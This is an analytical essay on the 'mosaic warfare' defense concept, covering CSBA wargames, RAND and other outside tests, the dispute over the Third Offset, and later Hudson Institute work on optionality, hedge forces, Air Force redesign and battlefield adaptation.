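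The players' trust in the software is also less impressive than it looks, because their quick acceptance of its plans could equally be a sign of over-reliance. Players who disliked a plan could only change the tasks and try again. They often relied on a single score that the software gave each plan, which the authors said was not a true measure of the force's capability. When players asked how an unusual plan would work, the software could not always provide an explanation.

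The organizers also assumed that engineers had solved four problems: supply, communications, machine control and autonomous vehicles. On supply, they noted that the scenarios lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles. A war in the Western Pacific could last longer and cover much greater distances.

The mosaic team received new units and new software together, so the games cannot show which helped more. A third team with traditional forces and the new software would have helped separate the two effects. Clark and colleagues accepted that a modeling tool might have sped up the traditional team, but thought the team would still have lost time assembling its forces by hand.

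### Outside tests and criticism

DARPA also took part in or paid for most of the other early tests, so they are independent of CSBA but not of the concept's sponsor. Some did have live opponents. *Mosaic Warfare* (Jensen and Paschkewitz 2019), an article with the same main title as CSBA's study, describes twelve games with students at Marine Corps University. A Marine force had to delay an enemy five times its size. The force was a conventional battalion in six games and a half-unmanned mosaic force in the other six. Players with the mosaic force used drones to surround the enemy and broke up its formation every time. But the article gives no results for the six conventional games, so readers cannot tell how much the drones helped.

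They also described 30 one-hour games of urban combat between teams of two to five officers. Managing many unmanned systems and their radio signals tended to overwhelm the teams, which supports CSBA's argument that commanders would need software and also shows how much they would depend on it. Several teams found that a decoy worked only if their opponents understood the radio signals well enough to notice it. This is closer to a test of the confusion hypothesis than anything in CSBA's games, and the result was mixed.

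In 2019 DARPA asked RAND to test the concept by modeling and simulation. RAND's *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* (2021) describes a simulation that compared units carrying every capability with units carrying only some. Splitting capabilities among units sped up attacks on simple targets. It helped against complex targets only when the units coordinated well, and RAND's researchers called investment in that coordination a critical need. CSBA's games had assumed that such coordination would work.

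*Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) used a classic game theory problem in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields. Whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield typically wins it. A player with small units can divide them more finely, for example by sending six against a block of five and keeping the rest for other battlefields. This advantage shrank as the forces grew, probably because each block was then a smaller share of the total. But it persisted at any force size when units had several capabilities and the battlefields responded to them differently. This result favors CSBA's varied force over a swarm of identical drones.

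RAND's *Distributed Kill Chains*, by O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, also compared a mosaic force to the human immune system. It concluded that such a force could survive the loss of many parts but might be wasteful and hard to control from one center. CSBA's design avoids some of the control problem by giving each commander only the units within reach. It doesn't remove the risk of mistakes between groups that have lost contact, such as firing on their own side, which RAND compared to an autoimmune disease.

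Buying the force could be harder than designing it. For *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, Predd, Schmid and colleagues (2021) ran a game in which players tried to buy it under Pentagon rules. They found that the Pentagon can already field single systems quickly, but mostly through exceptions to its normal process, and those exceptions probably would not work for a whole force. Clark and colleagues had expected trouble with buying the force, and recommended judging a new system by how much it improves the force across many simulated missions, instead of by whether it fills a gap that planners identified years earlier.

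A 2022 report for Norway's government by the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) called the concept speculative and warned of escalation. Clark and colleagues had conceded that an enemy might mistake a scattered, changing force for a sign of weakness or of a coming attack, and strike first. Allies might also doubt American resolve. They proposed keeping some large, familiar units in the forces that face rivals from day to day, and using a higher share of small units in reinforcements. This would make a crisis more predictable but remove some of the uncertainty the concept is meant to create.

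The war in Ukraine has since tested parts of the idea. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine*, an article that follows the war to February 2026, describes a system called GIS Arta that works much like CSBA's auction. It collects target reports from drones, radars and observers and assigns each target to the best-placed gun, missile or drone. Another program, Kropyva, keeps working offline when communications fail. Ukraine doesn't use the term "mosaic warfare". Cheap, connected units have proved useful there, but much of the fighting has remained a slow contest of attrition, with artillery and fixed positions. One likely reason is that Russia also has large numbers of drones. CSBA's games did not examine an enemy with a mosaic force of its own.

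### The dispute over the Third Offset

Clark, Patt and Schramm first set out their argument in April 2019 in the journal *Over the Horizon*, under the name "Decision Maneuver". They complained that Work's Third Offset Strategy had focused on AI and autonomous systems "without considering how they could change how military forces fight". Their example was Project Maven, which helped the military read drone images faster and more accurately but did not change how it planned missions. They were milder in the 2020 study, where they wrote that the strategy had focused "mostly" on technology and called this logical because military superiority had depended so closely on technology in the past.

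Work had answered this objection before they made it. In a Reagan Defense Forum speech posted by the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), he said that offset strategies were "not just about technology" and needed new ways of operating and organizing. He made the same point to the Air Force Association, according to European Security's *Deputy Secretary Discusses Third Offset, First Organizational Construct*. USNI News (2016) reported that he repeated it that October, when General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the military should experiment before writing doctrine.

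So the complaint is unfair to Work's intentions, but it has more force against what the Pentagon did. His five areas were mostly types of technology, and Maven did fit new software into an old routine. He gave a fuller account of how such a force would fight only in December 2020, and in it he endorsed mosaic warfare. By then the two sides disagreed about little except the record of the Third Offset. The mosaic study, by contrast, worked out a way of fighting but had to assume the technology.

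Clark and colleagues were also more willing than Work to use CSBA's old term, "revolution in military affairs". Work told the Reagan forum that the third offset was "not about" such a revolution, while Clark and colleagues presented Decision Maneuver as the next one.

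## Clark, Walton and Krepinevich at the Hudson Institute

Bryan Clark joined Hudson in late 2019 or early 2020. His profile, Hudson Institute's *Bryan Clark*, says he left CSBA in 2019, and Hudson Institute's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) lists him among the experts who joined between 1 April 2019 and 31 March 2020. CSBA still listed him as a fellow in its February 2020 mosaic warfare study, probably because he had finished the work before he left.

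Timothy Walton seems to have followed within months. CSBA's *Timothy A. Walton* (2019) lists him as a research fellow there in July 2019, and Hudson did not list him among its arrivals through March 2020. But Hudson published a report on the Navy by Clark, Walton and Seth Cropsey in 2020, so Walton probably moved between April and December of that year. Hudson does not appear to have announced either appointment separately, and neither man's Hudson biography gives a reason for leaving CSBA.

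### The Center for Defense Concepts and Technology

Hudson set up a new center under Clark, with Walton and Dan Patt on its founding staff. The press release, *Hudson Launches New Center for Defense Concepts and Technology*, is undated, but it lists John Walters as chief operating officer, and he became president in January 2021, according to his Hudson biography. Since Walton was already on the staff, the center probably opened between April and December 2020.

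The center aimed to connect strategy with new ways of fighting, judge which weapons those would require, and work out what they would cost. Its first subject was the role of information and decision-making in war, and Hudson called for maneuver and better decisions instead of attrition. Clark and Patt had argued for the same thing in the mosaic study, so Hudson took on an existing line of research along with two of the people behind it.

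Four of the center's seven advisers worked for technology companies. Christian Brose was at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and William Conley was at Mercury Systems, which makes military electronics. John Evans ran Carillon Technologies, and Tony Ierardi, a retired Army general, worked for the software company Rebellion Defense. The other three were Jaymie Durnan of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the retired Air Force general Michael Fantini, and Admiral Jonathan Greenert, a former chief of naval operations. Clark had been special assistant to the chief of naval operations before joining CSBA in 2013.

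Anduril would gain if the military bought many small autonomous units instead of a few large crewed ones. Patt also has business interests in the field. He helps with strategy at STR, a national security technology company, and with the automation and technology investments of Thomas H. Lee Partners, a private equity firm. The center's ideas probably did not come from its advisers, since Clark and Patt had argued for small autonomous units before the center existed. But Patt was already running a robotics company then.

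Harrison Schramm, the third author of the mosaic study, did not move to Hudson and was still writing for CSBA in 2022. Walton had worked mainly on logistics, missiles and the fleet at CSBA, and took up mosaic warfare at Hudson. His 2021 slides, *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, reused a figure from the CSBA study and presented results from mosaic wargames.

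Clark and Patt also stayed in contact with DARPA. Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office where mosaic warfare began, spoke at two Hudson Institute events in 2021, *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare and the Future of Joint Command and Control* in March and *Implementing Mosaic Warfare and Decision-Centric Operations* in August. Robert Work was on the March panel, three months after endorsing mosaic warfare in a CNAS commentary.

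### Optionality

At Hudson, Clark and Patt built their theory around optionality, the number and variety of courses of action open to a commander. Hudson's *JADC2 May Be Built to Fight the Wrong War* argues that a commander with more options is likely to find a good one sooner, while the enemy has to prepare for all of them. For example, an American commander might be able to jam a coastal radar or destroy it with a missile from a ship, a drone or a truck. If the ship has to withdraw, the commander still has three options, and the defenders have had to guard against all four from the start.

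Clark said at the March event that optionality depends on force design and on command and control (remarks reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Optionality*, 2021). Splitting large ships and formations into smaller, more specialized units creates options, and planning software helps the commander find and use them. Clark, Patt and Walton's *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare* (Hudson, 2021) is about the software.

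The Pentagon was then working on Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), an effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. Clark and Patt (2021) wanted JADC2 to favor "optionality over predictability and adaptability over connectivity". They thought it risked repeating the failure of network-centric warfare, which had depended on connecting everything.

In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a paper for a Japanese defense ministry symposium in December 2021, Clark explained why links alone would not be enough. The more units a staff can reach, the more combinations it has to compare, and a staff short of time will fall back on doctrine or habit, which an enemy can predict. Clark therefore wanted software that could also propose actions outside existing doctrine and estimate both a plan's chance of success and its effect on the enemy's choices.

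He described how a commander might use such software over a whole campaign. American forces would begin with many operations at once, including feints and probes, to overload the enemy's commanders and learn how they react. The American forces would then use what they learned to concentrate on the main targets, while expendable units kept other enemy forces busy. Finally, they would attack the remaining targets in unexpected ways.

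Clark also thought that the Pentagon needed a new way to judge its forces. Its planners normally forecast a scenario, assume a particular arrangement of American units and look for gaps. He proposed testing all the reasonable combinations of units across a realistic range of situations and reporting the results as a statistical distribution. His method would rank a force that succeeds 60 percent of the time in five scenarios above one that succeeds 90 percent of the time in the scenario planners expect but only 20 percent of the time in the other four. The usual method would rank them the other way because it considers only the expected scenario.

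This is a better measure than the complexity score in the CSBA study, which counted possible kill chains whether or not they would work. But it depends heavily on which situations planners call realistic, and on simulations good enough to score thousands of combinations. Clark accepted that the analysis would have to be less detailed than the Pentagon's current studies.

In *Can the U.S. Regain Battlefield Superiority against China?*, Clark, Patt and Walton applied the idea to readiness, the military's measure of whether its units are fit to fight. The Pentagon judges readiness by a unit's past availability and its performance in certification exercises. The three wanted it to assess what each part of a unit could contribute to future operations instead. A unit short of some equipment might then still count as useful, because a commander could combine its working parts with others.

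Clark's evidence that optionality helps in battle came from the CSBA wargames, in which the enemy followed a script. Walton's slides relied on mosaic wargames too. By the end of 2021, the move to Hudson had therefore produced a clearer theory but little new evidence for it.

Clark also limited where the theory applied. He wrote that a government fighting for its survival would probably turn to attrition, and that the firepower and toughness of individual units could then matter as much as decisions. An invasion of Taiwan might fall outside the theory, since China's leaders could see defeat there as a threat to their rule. In 2021 Clark was concerned mainly with lesser confrontations. In the video *Bryan Clark on the Future of War and Preparing for Gray-Zone Operations*, he said that the United States had prepared too much for intense war and too little for the gray zone, meaning coercion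 below the level of open war.

### Mission integration

Hudson's second report on the subject in 2021, *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare*, dealt with how to assemble such a force. It defines mission integration as combining military units for a specific problem close to the time of use. At present the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each put together their own packages of units and send them to a regional commander, who can do little to rearrange them. Each service also has a reason to offer only a few standard packages, because preparing and certifying more costs money.

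In his paper for the Japanese symposium, Clark explained how the alternative would work. A small cell on the regional commander's staff would pick a few difficult problems and keep checking how well the available forces could solve them. It would rearrange the forces whenever the gain outweighed the extra burden of transport, supply and protection. If it found that a new sensor or weapon would help a great deal, it would tell the engineers who could build one. Clark's closest existing model was the special operations forces, which already rely on small specialized units, though he thought it would be too expensive to train and equip the whole military the same way.

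At Hudson, Clark gave more attention to a problem that had been assumed away in the CSBA games. Small boats, drones and troop units often can't carry enough fuel to reach a distant war or protect themselves when they arrive. Larger ships and aircraft would have to bring them, and the military would need supply points more spread out than its present depots. These costs, which rise with the long distances in the Pacific, reduce the savings from buying small units.

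The study used a vignette, a fictional military problem, to show how mission integration might change an enemy's calculations without new weapons. A vignette can clarify a proposal but can't test it, because the authors choose what happens. Hudson's summary doesn't name a sponsor. Walton's slides connect the staff cells and a fund for missions to pilot programs in the 2022 defense authorization legislation, so Congress was at least considering similar ideas. The slides don't indicate whether Hudson's work was the reason.

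### From flexible forces to hedge forces

By 2024 the center was focusing on an invasion of Taiwan. Hudson Institute's *Hedging Bets* (2024) proposed "hedge forces" that could raise the risk to China and reduce American losses in such a war. The Pentagon could then keep more of the troop formations, amphibious ships and aircraft that matter less for Taiwan but are essential elsewhere. In related articles listed in Defense One's *Author Archive*, Clark and Patt called for hedge forces. They also called for drone swarms because the United States did not have enough missiles to stop China.

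Like the mosaic force, a hedge force emphasizes specialized units. The mosaic force was supposed to be useful in many situations because commanders could keep recombining it, while a hedge force deals with one especially dangerous situation so that the rest of the military doesn't have to. A hedge force is also politically easier to propose. The CSBA study had called for retiring some large units to pay for small ones, which is hard to get the services that own them to accept. *Hedging Bets* offered those services a reason to keep much of what they had. Clark later argued for hedges in the Navy in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*.

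The center also worked with people at other institutes. In January 2025 Hudson published *Concrete Sky*, which Walton wrote with Thomas Shugart, a former submarine officer and adjunct fellow at CNAS. They compared military airfields in the Western Pacific and found that China had more than doubled its aircraft shelters since the early 2010s, while the United States had built very few there. In July 2025 Walton and Shugart discussed threats to American bases with Senator John Boozman, according to Hudson Institute's *Center for Defense Concepts and Technology*.

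Airfields became central in Walton's next large study, *Flipping the Script* (Walton and Patt, 2026), which proposed dividing the Air Force into three main parts. An "Edge Force" close to China would use truck-launched missiles, drones and high-altitude balloons that don't need runways. A "Pulsed Force", mainly bombers, would strike from far away, and a "Core Force" of more familiar aircraft would use scattered airfields. All three would depend on better-protected bases and on forces that blind or deceive China's sensors.

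They simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan around 2035 with four versions of the Air Force. The table counts "effects chains", which are like kill chains but can end in something other than a strike, such as jamming.

| Result | Current plan | More aircraft | Balanced force | Balanced force, no extra money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost over a decade | None | About $100 billion | About $100 billion | About none |
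| Average effects chains available | 715 | 896 | 2,631 | 1,148 |
| US aircraft destroyed | 14% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Chinese aircraft destroyed | 1% | 1% | 22% | 9% |
| Airfields fighters can still use at the end | 45% | 35% | 95% | 75% |
| Does China's landing succeed? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Comparing the two $100 billion forces is useful because both spend the same amount of extra money. Buying nearly 500 more aircraft hardly changed the outcome, since China destroyed many of them on the ground. The cheapest force that stopped the landing had about 200 fewer aircraft than the current plan.

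It is harder to tell how much of this came from optionality. The balanced force had 3.7 times as many effects chains as the current plan, but it also had safer airfields, more refueling and more than twice the capacity to fire weapons. An Air Force that keeps 95 percent of its airfields open would do better even if its commanders had no more options than before. Walton and Patt didn't present the chain count as the sole cause, and its effect can't be separated from the effects of the other changes in their results. They also warned that without better air defense and fuel supplies from the rest of the military, the United States should expect to lose a major war whatever the Air Force did.

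In their acknowledgments, they thank Mark Gunzinger, Walton's co-author on CSBA's 2019 Air Force study, for help with an earlier project on the reach of combat aircraft.

### The turn from deciding to adapting

A month later, the center published a larger revision of the theory. Clark, Crone and Patt, in *The Quick and the Dead*, argued that advantage now comes from changing a force between battles faster than the enemy can respond. They called this "Adaptation in Contact". It works as a loop:

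1. Units in combat and intelligence agencies collect data on what the enemy is doing.
2. Engineers use the data to change software, tactics or equipment, and test the changes.
3. The military sends the changes to its units before the enemy can adjust, and the loop begins again.

Their main example was Ukraine's naval drones. Ukrainian teams changed the hulls, explosives and steering software after each attack, and a small force kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water. Clark and his co-authors wrote that a faster-adapting force can "decisively defeat" one with better firepower. The land war fits that claim less well, because both armies have adapted quickly and each has canceled much of the other's advantage.

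The report departs on a basic point from the mosaic study, in which Clark and Patt looked for advantage in faster and better decisions during a battle. Clark and his colleagues now wrote that a brilliant tactical decision helps only the unit that makes it, and that an enemy countermeasure can quickly undo it. They also gave AI a smaller role, arguing that without faster ways to turn ideas into working equipment, it "simply thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks". The bottlenecks they meant were the gap between fighting units and those who equip them, the barriers between military operations and intelligence, and budgets based on predicted needs.

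The report also returned to Clark's 2015 CSBA study with John Stillion, which had already stressed fast adaptation. The war in Ukraine gave him a much better example. But his labels look less reliable now, because he and Patt presented decision-making as the next revolution in military affairs in 2019 and adaptation as the next one in 2026.

The center has maintained close ties with the Pentagon and industry. In March 2025 Clark interviewed Wahid Nawabi, chief executive of the drone maker AeroVironment, about autonomous systems. In June 2026 he and Patt hosted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to discuss bringing AI to the battlefield. In November Clark presented *Righting the Ship*, a new fleet plan that accounts for likely limits on money and sailors. He still directs the center, and Walton and Patt are now senior fellows there.

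### Krepinevich at two institutes

Andrew Krepinevich arrived at Hudson before Clark. The 2019 annual report describes his work but doesn't list him as a new arrival, so he must have joined before April 2019. He testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the military balance had been shifting toward China for decades and that the Pentagon was slow to develop new ways of fighting. He wanted Congress to hold hearings on the problem, speed up new weapons and look for measures that would cost China more than they cost the United States.

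Krepinevich's affiliations overlapped more than Clark's. He stayed at CSBA as a fellow until 2017. In 2020, CNAS published his study of how a long war between great powers might unfold, and by 2023 he was both a senior fellow at Hudson and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS.

His main book from these years is *The Origins of Victory* (2023), which returns to the revolution in military affairs that he had studied at ONA three decades earlier. He examines four militaries that changed how they fought: the British navy before the First World War, the German army and the American navy between the world wars, and the American air force between Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. He argues that the successful militaries had a clear problem to solve, tested their ideas in exercises and kept reform-minded leaders in their posts for a long time, and that new technology was rarely enough without these conditions.

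Krepinevich thinks another such revolution is under way. He lists AI among its causes, along with biotechnology, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons, so AI is less central to his argument than to Work's. *The Quick and the Dead* makes a similar historical argument, that although every major power in 19th-century Europe had railroads, only Prussia organized its army to exploit them. Clark did not necessarily take this argument from Krepinevich, since it had been common in the field since the 1990s.

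All four of Krepinevich's cases are successes, so they can't show how often militaries did the same things and failed. The German case also casts doubt on the value of such a lead. Germany's new methods brought it quick victories in 1939 and 1940, but it lost the war to countries that could produce far more and learned to fight in similar ways.
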